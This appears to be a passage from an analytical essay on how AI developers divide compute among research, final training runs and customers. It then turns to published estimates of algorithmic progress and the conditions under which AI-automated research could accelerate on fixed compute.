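If a developer can rent as much compute as it likes at a fixed price, using more for one purpose doesn't leave less for another. The developer expands each use until the last unit is worth just what it costs to rent. At a rent of $4 million a unit, the developer in the example uses 100 units for research and 67 for customers. If the value of research then doubles, the developer rents 300 more units to bring research to 400, and still uses 67 for customers.

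When better AI doubles both values, the effect on the split can depend on whether compute is scarce. A developer with a fixed stock keeps the same split, but one that rents compute increases research from 100 to 400 units and customers' compute from 67 to 83, which raises research's share from 60 to 83 per cent. This increase depends on the shape of the two curves. In the example, the returns to extra compute fall much faster for sales than for research.

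A developer that owns its chips can rent them out, so using them for its own research costs it the market rent. SpaceX split its chips between the two uses, according to an extract from its share-sale filing that Willison (2026) published. It was training its Grok 5 model at one of its data centres while renting capacity there and at another site to Anthropic, a competitor, which agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

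The compute market is far from one where anyone can rent any amount at a single price. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When suppliers have no compute left to rent, a developer has a fixed stock to divide, at least until new data centres open.

Long contracts also make it hard to cut back on compute. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's commitments to cloud suppliers with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. The SpaceX deal is more flexible, because either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Suppose the developer with 100 units loses customers and its revenue falls by half, while the value of research stays the same. The best r rises from 48 to 76, the same as if research had doubled in value. A slump in sales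 could therefore lead to more research for a while, if the developer could still pay its bills and didn't expect the slump to last.

### Paying for research before it earns anything

The comparison of marginal values assumes that the developer can pay for research now and collect the benefits later. In the rental example, the 67 units for customers bring in $533 million and cost $267 million in rent, leaving $267 million. The 100 units for research cost $400 million, so a developer without outside money could afford only 67 of them, even though all 100 are worth more than their rent.

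While GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model, the company's revenue after serving costs covered less than half of what it had spent on research and development in the four months before the model's launch. Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that the research was a bad investment, since some of it will help later models and investors often fund growth ahead of profit. Uber, for example, lost a total of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year.

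Outside funding lets a developer spend more on research in a given year than its sales would cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. In its November filing, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. With that much cash, Anthropic can fund research well beyond its sales, so the supply of chips probably limits it more than money does at present. But its commitments for future compute are several times its cash, so it will eventually need revenue or more investors.

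Investors also require a return on their money. The riskier they think research is, the more heavily they discount its future profits, and the less research a profit-maximising developer should do. If investors fund research mainly because they hope for very large profits, a change in their mood could reduce research quickly even if nothing had changed inside the laboratory.

Developers' owners may not want to maximise profit. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of other people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Its founders will together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. Anthropic could therefore do more research than would maximise profit, or less if the people in control thought faster progress was dangerous.

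### How long research keeps its value

The value of research depends on how long the resulting advantage lasts. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured this with weekly sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch AI models by changing one line of code. A typical frontier model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by 96 per cent in a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and price cuts explained almost none of the decline.

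The knowledge behind a model lasts longer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a new release puts a developer ahead, its lead in capability shrinks by about 40 to 50 per cent a year. In their account, some of the lead lasts because the developer carries data, methods and infrastructure forward into its next models.

How quickly income fades has a large effect on what research is worth. If income starts at $1 a year and shrinks continuously at a rate d, and the developer discounts at a rate i, it is worth 1/(i + d) dollars today. With i at 0.1, income that fades as fast as a single model's share (a d of 3.2) is worth 30 cents. Income that fades as fast as a developer's lead (a d of about 0.6) is worth $1.43, nearly five times as much. A developer that judged research only by the next model's sales would do far too little of it.

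These rates probably overstate how fast developers lose business in general. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than a company that has built a model into its own systems and signed a contract. The market was also growing very fast, so a model could lose most of its share but much less of its dollar revenue.

### Racing for a lead

Competition also makes it costly for a developer to stop releasing new models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading developer that did so would lose about 87 per cent of its share in a year. If every developer of proprietary models stopped at once, each would still lose about 41 per cent, mostly to models that anyone can download and run. A large part of the return to research is therefore revenue that the developer would otherwise lose.

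Economists have studied this kind of incentive since the late 1970s in models of patent races, where firms compete to be first with an invention. A firm that speeds up gains partly by reducing its rivals' chances of winning, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from a change of winner.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the idea to AI developers. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to put into research, and reaching very advanced AI earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Three equal developers each have a one-in-three chance, but one that gets a year ahead of the other two raises its chance to 55 per cent. If the prize were $30 billion, the lead would be worth $6.5 billion to that developer, all of it taken from the others. If all three speed up equally, each still has a one-in-three chance but has put more into research.

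In the main version of the model, developers put 11 per cent of their compute into research when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, when there are four or five. If the prize didn't depend on speed, three developers would put in only 0.33 per cent.

These percentages are illustrations, not predictions, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three developers would arrive at 50 per cent. The developers' payoffs also leave out revenue from customers, so only the risk of a catastrophe holds research back in the model. With sales included, no developer would find 95 per cent attractive unless the prize was worth far more than its current business. More rivals don't always mean more research. If each extra developer adds its own risk of catastrophe instead of sharing a fixed total, the contest's pull towards research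 on each developer is strongest with three developers and weakens as more join.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. In the example with 100 units, if the prospect of a lead doubles the private value of research and does not change current sales, r rises from 48 to 76. The developer is still maximising profit, but it does much more research than it would as a monopolist. This could help explain why training spending has grown faster than it can in Hao and Merrill's monopoly model.

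### Copying and distillation

Rivals can also learn from a developer's research without paying for it. They read its papers, hire its staff and study its products, and they can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Economists call such benefits to others spillovers. Spillovers reduce the private return to research even when they make research more valuable to society.

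Gan considers the extreme case in which every developer publishes its findings immediately. No developer can get ahead, so moving faster no longer helps it win the prize, and research falls to the level that the developers would choose if they acted together. In practice, developers publish later and leave things out, so some of the incentive to race remains.

Faster copying has a similar but smaller effect. Suppose distillation doubles the rate at which a developer's lead disappears, from 0.6 to 1.2. At a discount rate of 0.1, the value of a lead that initially earns $1 a year falls from $1.43 to 77 cents, or by 46 per cent. If the value of research in the 100-unit example falls by the same percentage, r drops from 48 to 32, and the 16 units no longer used for research go to customers.

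That calculation assumes that copying doesn't affect today's sales. If copies also undercut the current model and reduce revenue by 46 per cent, r stays at 48. A developer might even do more research, because only a new lead would let it escape competitors who have caught up. For companies that do the copying, distillation replaces some of their own experiments and takes less compute, which leaves more for customers or for research that they can't copy.

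Racing and spillovers have opposite effects on research spending, so whether companies do too much research overall depends on which effect is stronger. Zhang and colleagues divide the profit that a better model takes from rivals by the benefits to customers that its developer can't charge for. The ratio is 0.74 in their main estimate and between 0.15 and 0.89 under other assumptions about prices. A ratio below 1 means that AI developers invest too little from society's point of view, if rivals' plans stay fixed. The estimate counts only the software developers who buy AI models and the companies that sell them. It leaves out the catastrophes in Gan's model, and including them could reverse the conclusion.

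### Keeping a strong model in-house

A developer can slow copying by not selling its best model. Distillation needs large numbers of outputs, and rivals can't collect them from a model that only the developer's staff can use. The developer can also do research with the chips that would have served the model to customers.

Secrecy also delays competitors' reactions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's internal capabilities become visible and earn profits only after a lag. A longer lag lets the firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes a race harder to avoid.

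A developer that keeps a new model for internal research loses the revenue from selling it. Suppose the developer with 100 units has a new model that would double both its revenue and the value of its research. If it sells the model, it keeps r at 48 and gets a total of $2,032 million. If it uses the model only for research and keeps selling the old one, r rises to 76 but the total is only $1,648 million. Selling the new model is more profitable unless doing so helps rivals enough to cut the value of the developer's research by more than about 37 per cent.

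A developer that holds a model back for three months may win only about half the market share it could have had, because the research that halves an existing model's share in 12 weeks also improves the products an unreleased model will have to compete with. The case for waiting is strongest when the model speeds up research a lot, rivals could learn much from its outputs, and chips are too scarce to serve many customers.

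A developer can sell a model and still keep its strongest form for itself. In their study for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson pointed out that a company could sell a version that uses little compute per task and let its own researchers run the same model with far more. A developer that cared only about research wouldn't serve customers at all, unless it needed their money to buy more chips.

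## How allocation changes the pace of algorithmic progress

How many months a developer loses by dividing its staff and compute poorly depends on how fast research and algorithms are already improving. Published estimates of that speed vary widely.

### Measured rates of progress

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The compute needed to reach a given accuracy at that task halved about every eight months, so algorithmic efficiency, A, nearly tripled each year.

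Later estimates try to include post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI model completes half the time. They compared models of different sizes within two openly published families and found that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Time horizons have grown faster than rising training compute can explain, and the researchers attributed the rest of the growth to better algorithms, which gives a rate of algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year.

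*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale of capability, and its main method estimates algorithmic progress at sixfold a year. Epoch AI's February 2026 review of these studies, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold.

Running a finished model has also become cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, partly because of cheaper chips and stronger competition. To remove both effects, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, whose sellers have little room for a mark-up, and divided by the fall in chip prices. The remaining gain was about threefold a year. Raw prices may now be falling faster, since Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the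 rate was 13-fold a year.

| Source | Compute needed to | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pretrain to a fixed accuracy | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | train to a fixed time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | train to a fixed capability score | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | train to a fixed capability, all stages | 10× | 2× to 50× |
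| *The Price of Progress* | run a model at a fixed benchmark score | 3× | 1.5× to 7× |

The ranges are wide mainly because developers rarely disclose training compute, so each estimate depends on few models. Comparing just two models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If training efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 240-million-fold in a year.

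The statistical models also rest on doubtful assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Some have better methods than others, and according to Epoch AI, correcting for this could change the estimate by a large factor.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, also complicates estimates of A. These estimates usually count only the compute that trained the small model, not the compute that trained the larger one, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of that model's training compute.

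Distillation may also explain most of the fall in the cost of running models, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, argues. When the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too and reach scores that used to require a bigger model. If distillation does explain most of the fall, the similar threefold rates for pretraining and inference are mostly a coincidence, and one is not evidence for the other.

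### What a poor split costs

Suppose research output is

R = L^0.3 · E^0.5 · K^0.2

where L is the number of researchers, E is experimental compute and K is research inference compute. These exponents are illustrative. If the number of researchers and the total research compute are both fixed, R is highest when K gets 0.2/(0.5 + 0.2) of the compute, or 29 per cent.

| K's share of research compute | Research output lost | Gain in R from moving a little compute to K, per unit of R given up |
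|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 40 |
| 5% | 19% | 7.6 |
| 10% | 9% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 1.5% | 1.6 |
| 29% | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 2% | 0.6 |
| 60% | 13% | 0.3 |

Small errors in the split reduce R only slightly. At the best split, the last unit of compute adds the same amount to R in either use, so moving one unit from AI researchers to experiments barely changes R. A larger error misplaces more units and loses more on each one, so near the best split, doubling the error makes the loss about four times as large. Losses rise even faster when K is close to zero, because the few AI researchers left are then extremely valuable.

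A developer therefore doesn't need precise estimates of its returns. If it thought the exponent on K was 0.125 instead of 0.2, it would choose a 20 per cent share and lose only 1.5 per cent of its research. It would choose a 5 per cent share only if it underestimated the exponent by a factor of more than seven, which could easily happen with an input as new as AI researchers.

Allocation errors reduce research output more if AI researchers and experiments are complements. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between E and K and the same best split, a 20 per cent share would reduce research output by 3 per cent and a 5 per cent share would reduce it by 42 per cent.

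### From lost output to lost time

If a developer always loses the same percentage of its research output, A is lower but grows at the same rate, because A is proportional to R^(λ/β) in steady growth. For example, if the loss is 20 per cent and the return to research (λ/β) is 1, A is 20 per cent lower and the developer needs 25 per cent more compute to train an equally good model.

If A triples every year, it makes up a 20 per cent shortfall in

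ln(1/0.8) / ln 3 = 0.20 years

or about two and a half months. The developer reaches each level of A that much later than it could have, but it doesn't fall any further behind. By the same calculation, a 5 per cent share for K causes a delay of just over two months, and a 20 per cent share a delay of about five days.

This result hardly depends on which measured rate of progress is right. In steady growth, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of R, so the return to research cancels out:

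delay = ln(1/(1 − loss)) / growth rate of R

If A rises tenfold a year while R only triples, the return to research is about 2.1. Losing 20 per cent of R then lowers A by 37 per cent, but A also recovers faster, so the delay is still two and a half months. The delay depends much more on how fast research inputs grow. If R grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same loss would delay the developer by six and a half months.

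The delay builds up gradually, because progress slows at first and then returns to its old rate. If R triples every year, half of the slowdown is gone after about eight months when λ is 1, and after about 15 months when λ is 0.5. Whitfill and colleagues likewise expect such adjustments to take months as long as compute keeps growing as fast as it has.

Correcting a bad split has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer permanently raises R to 25 per cent above its old path, and the return to research is 1.

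| | Growth of A before | First year after | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 3.0× | 3.5× | 3.1× | 3.0× |
| λ = 0.5 | 3.0× | 3.3× | 3.2× | 3.1× |

After one year, this looks like an acceleration. With λ at 1, a forecaster who took 3.5-fold as the new trend would overestimate the level of A after five years by about 70 per cent. The mistake would be even easier to make if the correction were spread over several years, because each step would temporarily speed up progress again.

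The recent shift of compute to AI researchers could be a correction of this kind. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference rose 100-fold. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the illustrative formula gives a 2.4-fold rise in R. But the formula keeps the exponent on K fixed, and AI models improved a lot in those six months, so OpenAI may have been responding to better models rather than correcting an old mistake. A year of faster progress, such as METR found at Anthropic, can't show how much of the gain will last.

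### When the best split keeps moving

Misallocation slows the growth of research output only if the percentage of output lost rises over time. Suppose AI improves so that each year the exponent on K rises by 0.1 and the exponent on E falls by 0.1. Starting from exponents of 0.1 and 0.6, the best share for K rises from 14 to 57 per cent in three years. A developer that keeps the share at 14 per cent loses 5 per cent of its research output after one year, 15 per cent after two and 29 per cent after three. If a developer that adjusts perfectly triples its output every year, this one's output grows 2.9-fold in the first year, 2.7-fold in the second and 2.5-fold in the third.

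A developer that never adjusts its split has lower growth until the best share stops changing. After that, its loss is constant and its growth recovers, but it stays behind. A developer that moves to the best split every year, but always a year late, loses much less, at 3 to 5 per cent.

The division between experiments and final training runs works in a similar way. Whitfill and colleagues measure a model's training by its effective compute, A·T, where T is training compute. In their main model, experimental compute is the only research input, so in the long run

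growth of A·T = growth of T + (λ/β) · growth of E

If the developer keeps the split constant, T and E both grow as fast as its total research and development compute, and the split affects only the level of A·T. That level is highest when final runs get a share of 1/(1 + λ/β), which is half if the return to research, λ/β, is 1. But OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research and development compute on final runs in 2024. For a tenth to be the best share, the return to research would have to be 9, well above published estimates. The model probably leaves out much of what OpenAI gets from its other compute, such as synthetic data for the final runs.

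Only growing inputs produce lasting growth in this model, so slower compute growth would do more harm than any constant misallocation. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving the growth rate of research and development compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons, or reduce it by about 45 per cent if staff numbers kept growing as before. A better split could compensate only once, since moving K's share from 5 to 29 per cent raises R by 23 per cent and no further reallocation between K and E can add to that. The model assumes that AI doesn't speed up research, which rules out the feedback that might keep progress going on fixed compute.

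### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these calculations assume that a gain in A is equally useful in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its components with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the older version needed less than twice as much compute.

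They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. In other words, its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the size of training runs in 2023, they estimated these gains since 2012:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Does the gain depend on scale? |
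|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× | Yes |
| A better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | No |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

The total is equivalent to 2.1-fold growth a year. Measured in doublings, 88 per cent of it comes from the two changes that depend on scale. In small training runs, all known improvements since 2012 together give a gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. That figure includes outside estimates for better data and other changes that could not be tested. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which did not allow gains to depend on scale, had estimated a 22,000-fold gain overall and attributed only about a fifth of it to the Transformer.

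The large-scale figures are much less certain than the small-scale ones. The biggest LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would greatly change the result. Researchers have also put far more effort into scaling Transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which observes falling compute requirements directly, has too little data to test whether the decline depends on scale.

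If the finding is right, A can appear to rise without any new research. Developers who stopped inventing algorithms and only trained larger and larger versions of one modern Transformer design would still see their efficiency rise by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Their efficiency would not rise when measured against a simpler Transformer.

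This affects both the return to research and the harm done by poor allocation. Suppose A triples every year, but growing training runs account for 63 per cent annual growth, leaving research to account for only 1.8-fold growth a year. If R also triples each year, the return to research is about 0.56 instead of 1. Losing 20 per cent of research output then lowers A by about 12 per cent, and the delay falls from two and a half months to less than one and a half. But the loss from taking compute away from training runs is larger than it seemed, because smaller runs also make existing algorithms less effective.

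Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth shows how much depends on this question. He pools four sources, including the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that doesn't depend on scale. That part grew by only 9 per cent a year, while the pooled estimate is 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

### Would a compute-limited developer search elsewhere?

Cunningham and colleagues compare two extreme ways in which better algorithms could raise a model's capability, C. In the usual version,

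C = A · T

so algorithms can replace any amount of training compute. In the other version,

C = min(A, T) · T

better algorithms help only if training runs are large enough to use them. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until the developer trains on more compute. A developer that used all its new chips for research and never enlarged its training runs would eventually stop improving its AI models.

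But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that past algorithms may favour large training runs because developers expected to have more compute each year. A developer has little reason to look for methods that need more compute than it will ever have, and couldn't test them if it found them. For the same reason, a developer whose compute stopped growing would start looking for methods that work well in runs it has enough compute for. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors focus on ideas that make good use of the inputs they expect to have. If this is right, the history of AI is weak evidence of how fast algorithms could improve on fixed compute, because no frontier developer has had to improve them that way.

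The history of the second change in the table is one piece of evidence that research follows scale. For years, developers made their models too large for the data they trained on. This wasted little compute while training runs were small, and researchers corrected the mistake in 2022, soon after it had begun to waste a lot.

The NanoGPT speedrun suggests that people can make fast progress at a fixed scale when that is their goal. Its contestants made training about five times as fast each year on the same eight chips. However, some of that gain came from using the chips more fully, which has a limit, and contestants could borrow ideas from developers with far more compute.

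A comparison over a longer period gives a lower rate of progress. Nanochat, a small language model from 2026, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about a six-hundredth as much to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and better use of the chips for 2.5. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

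Better data may be the most promising direction for a developer with limited compute. Epoch AI notes that AI capabilities improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than algorithms that favour large runs. But distillation only makes the capabilities of a developer's best existing model cheaper to reproduce, and going beyond them still requires someone to train a stronger model to distil from.

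The main objection is that many people have already had good reason to search for such methods. University groups and small companies have worked with little compute for more than a decade, yet gains in small training runs have averaged only about 1.5-fold a year. Large developers also had reason to look, because a method that halves the compute for every training run saves them the most money. Developers may have neglected methods that work only in small runs because they expected compute to grow, but that doesn't explain why they failed to find methods that work equally well at every size. Epoch AI's review makes a similar point and concludes that large gains on fixed training compute are probably hard to find, though perhaps not for AI systems much more capable than today's researchers.

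A developer with limited compute could also miss its best options because they look unimpressive in small tests. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, but this training became very valuable with larger models.

If training runs stopped growing and developers found no new direction, progress might slow to the small-run rate of 1.5-fold a year. A tenfold gain in A would then take almost six years, compared with about two at threefold a year. None of the poor splits between experiments and AI researchers causes nearly as long a delay, so which algorithms a developer looks for may matter more than how it divides its research compute.

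## Can faster research sustain itself on fixed compute?

The projected slowdown to 1.5-fold a year assumes that AI contributes no more to research than it did in the past. If AI systems do more of the work, each improvement in algorithms adds to the effort behind the next one. Progress could then speed up even if a developer added no researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, keeps rising as A rises, with human labour and physical compute fixed.

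### From better algorithms to more research

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of the loop. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms.

Automating research doesn't stop ideas from getting harder to find. If AI labour is the only research input and grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), as in Whitfill and Wu's case of σ above 1. Growth then speeds up only if λ is greater than β. The mathematician I. J. Good attached no such condition in 1965, when he wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion.

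In this example, λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year. If β is 1.25, the return to research, λ/β, is 0.8 and each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the one before, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. If β is 0.8, the return is 1.25 and each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to 7.7 years, at which point A would be infinite. This is called a singularity, and it mainly shows that the equation must stop describing reality before then.

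Most estimates of the return from past data are above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. At those values, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if there were no other bottleneck. An estimate from computer chess is lower, at 0.83.

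### A threshold for partly automated research

Developers haven't automated all of their research, so Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also works when people do much of it. A higher A raises the capability of AI models, C. More capable models raise research output, R, which speeds up the improvement of A. For progress to accelerate, a 1 per cent rise in A has to raise dA/dt by more than 1 per cent:

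(1−β) + λ × (elasticity of R to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of A on the next discovery, and the second is the effect through AI. Subtracting 1−β from both sides and dividing by β gives

return to research × elasticity of R to C × elasticity of C to A > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because both A and the main research inputs have roughly tripled each year. For the last term, the elasticity of C to A, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each point multiplies C by e (about 2.7). Training with e times as much compute adds about 6.5 points, so the elasticity is 6.5 if better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

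The elasticity of R to C therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that research output has to rise by at least 15 per cent (continuously compounded) for each point gained on the index. For example, replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, would have to raise Anthropic's research output by that much.

Doubling A adds about 4.5 points to the index. At the threshold, each point raises research output by 15 per cent, so doubling A also doubles research output. That is just enough for the next doubling of A to take as long as the last.

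### Fourfold over 16 points

To compare this threshold with experience, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. The average gain per point is

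ln(4)/16 = 0.087

or about 9 per cent. At that rate, doubling A raises research output by 48 per cent, when it would have to double it. The product of the three terms is 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs.

A loop of that strength still speeds up progress while other inputs are growing. If the strength stayed at 0.56, A would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback, given the same growth in staff and chips. But if staff and chips were fixed, A's growth would gradually fade.

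The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Anthropic's staff tend to overestimate their gains, and research output rises less than staff productivity when it also depends on experiments. If the elasticity of R to labour is 0.5, a fourfold rise in productivity only doubles R, a gain of about 4 per cent per point. Also, the 16 points measure the gap to Opus 4.8, but the staff were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the gain per point is lower still.

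The average may also understate the latest gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Inference probably takes a growing share of research spending too, and in their formula for AI labour, a larger share makes research respond more to capability. If the gain per point started at zero and rose in a straight line over the 16 points, a fourfold total would make the latest point worth 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. A twofold total would make it worth 9 per cent.

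The threshold itself depends on the return to research:

| Yearly growth of A | Yearly growth of R | Return to research | Gain in R needed per point | Strength of the loop at 9% a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 6× | 3× | 1.6 | 9% | 0.92 |
| 10× | 3× | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |
| 3× | 8× | 0.5 | 29% | 0.30 |

The threefold growth of A covers only models' initial training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study on which the capabilities index is based, estimates algorithmic progress at sixfold a year. Using that figure with the index seems more consistent and lowers the threshold to almost exactly the estimated gain. The last row covers the opposite risk, that research inputs have recently grown much faster than threefold because developers run so many more AI researchers.

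METR researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" in a note on it and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues, drawing on the same paper, judge that the gains are still below the threshold but likely approaching it. Even the claim that the gains are below the threshold is uncertain, because the threshold varies so much in the table.

### Short-lived spurts

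The condition applies only at a given moment, because the elasticities can change. Cunningham and colleagues describe a spurt of progress that occurs when AI can improve only some of a developer's algorithms. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, half of them on a process that AI can make more efficient. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the run to 55 hours, but another tenfold gain cuts it only to 50.5. Progress may be very fast at first, but it stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

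The acceleration could also be confined to work that computers can check quickly, such as optimising code. To keep the loop going, AI systems need only the skills that help with AI research. They might get better at those skills ever faster while improving slowly in fields such as biology, where real-world feedback is slow and expensive.

The value of 6.5 may also be too high for a developer with fixed training compute, because it comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. If some new algorithms help only in larger runs, a developer that can't enlarge its runs benefits less from them. If it gets only half the benefit, the elasticity falls to 3.25 and the required gain in research output doubles to about 31 per cent a point.

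### Two conditions that must both hold

Tadepalli separates two effects that Cunningham and colleagues combine in C. As A rises, AI does more work per chip on the tasks it can already perform, and it becomes able to perform more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, inference efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the human-only share of tasks, 1−α, shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). A self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips and staff requires both

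efficiency return = λη/β > 1

and

capability return = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

Neither condition is enough on its own, because research output has two limits. It can't exceed L + X, the total supply of human labour (L) and AI labour (X). It also can't exceed L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), the ceiling imposed by tasks that only humans can do. The efficiency return is the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of research output in steady growth. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles for each doubling of research output in steady growth.

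If efficiency improves quickly but the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks slowly, the extra AI labour goes to tasks that already have plenty of it while researchers struggle with the rest. If capability improves quickly but efficiency doesn't, AI takes on more tasks with almost the same amount of labour. Progress then slows because ideas keep getting harder to find while output can't rise above L + X, which is almost constant.

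Research never becomes fully automated in this model, because the human-only share approaches zero without reaching it. Whether research accelerates depends on how fast that share shrinks. At σ = 0.61, reducing the share by 24 per cent doubles the ceiling, so the capability condition isn't especially demanding.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues also treat inference efficiency separately, but their loop through inference adds to the main loop, so strength in one can help make up for weakness in the other. Their condition differs from Tadepalli's partly because it concerns the present, when both kinds of improvement may raise research output. His conditions describe the long run, by which time the slower kind of improvement has become the bottleneck. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while even if one of his conditions failed.

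### From time horizons to a share of research

Nobody can observe η, μ and β directly, because A in Tadepalli's model has no natural unit. Dividing one growth rate by another avoids this problem. In steady growth, the efficiency return equals the growth rate of inference efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. His central estimates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, continuously compounded, or 2.5-fold growth in efficiency and 2.4-fold growth in research staff:

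0.92/0.86 = 1.07

The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has measured α over time. Tadepalli infers α's growth from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. To convert a longer horizon into a larger automated share, he needs to know how much working time goes to tasks of each length.

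He estimates this from 96 METR test tasks with measured human completion times. Above four hours, the share of total working time in tasks longer than T falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the time horizon therefore automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work.

Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about sevenfold growth a year. Part of that growth came from larger training runs, which a developer with fixed compute couldn't repeat. Tadepalli uses an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues to attribute 46 per cent of it to algorithms. The capability return is then

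(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86)

or 3.45 with unrounded inputs. Here 1.93 is the growth rate of the time horizon.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of inference efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Growth of time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
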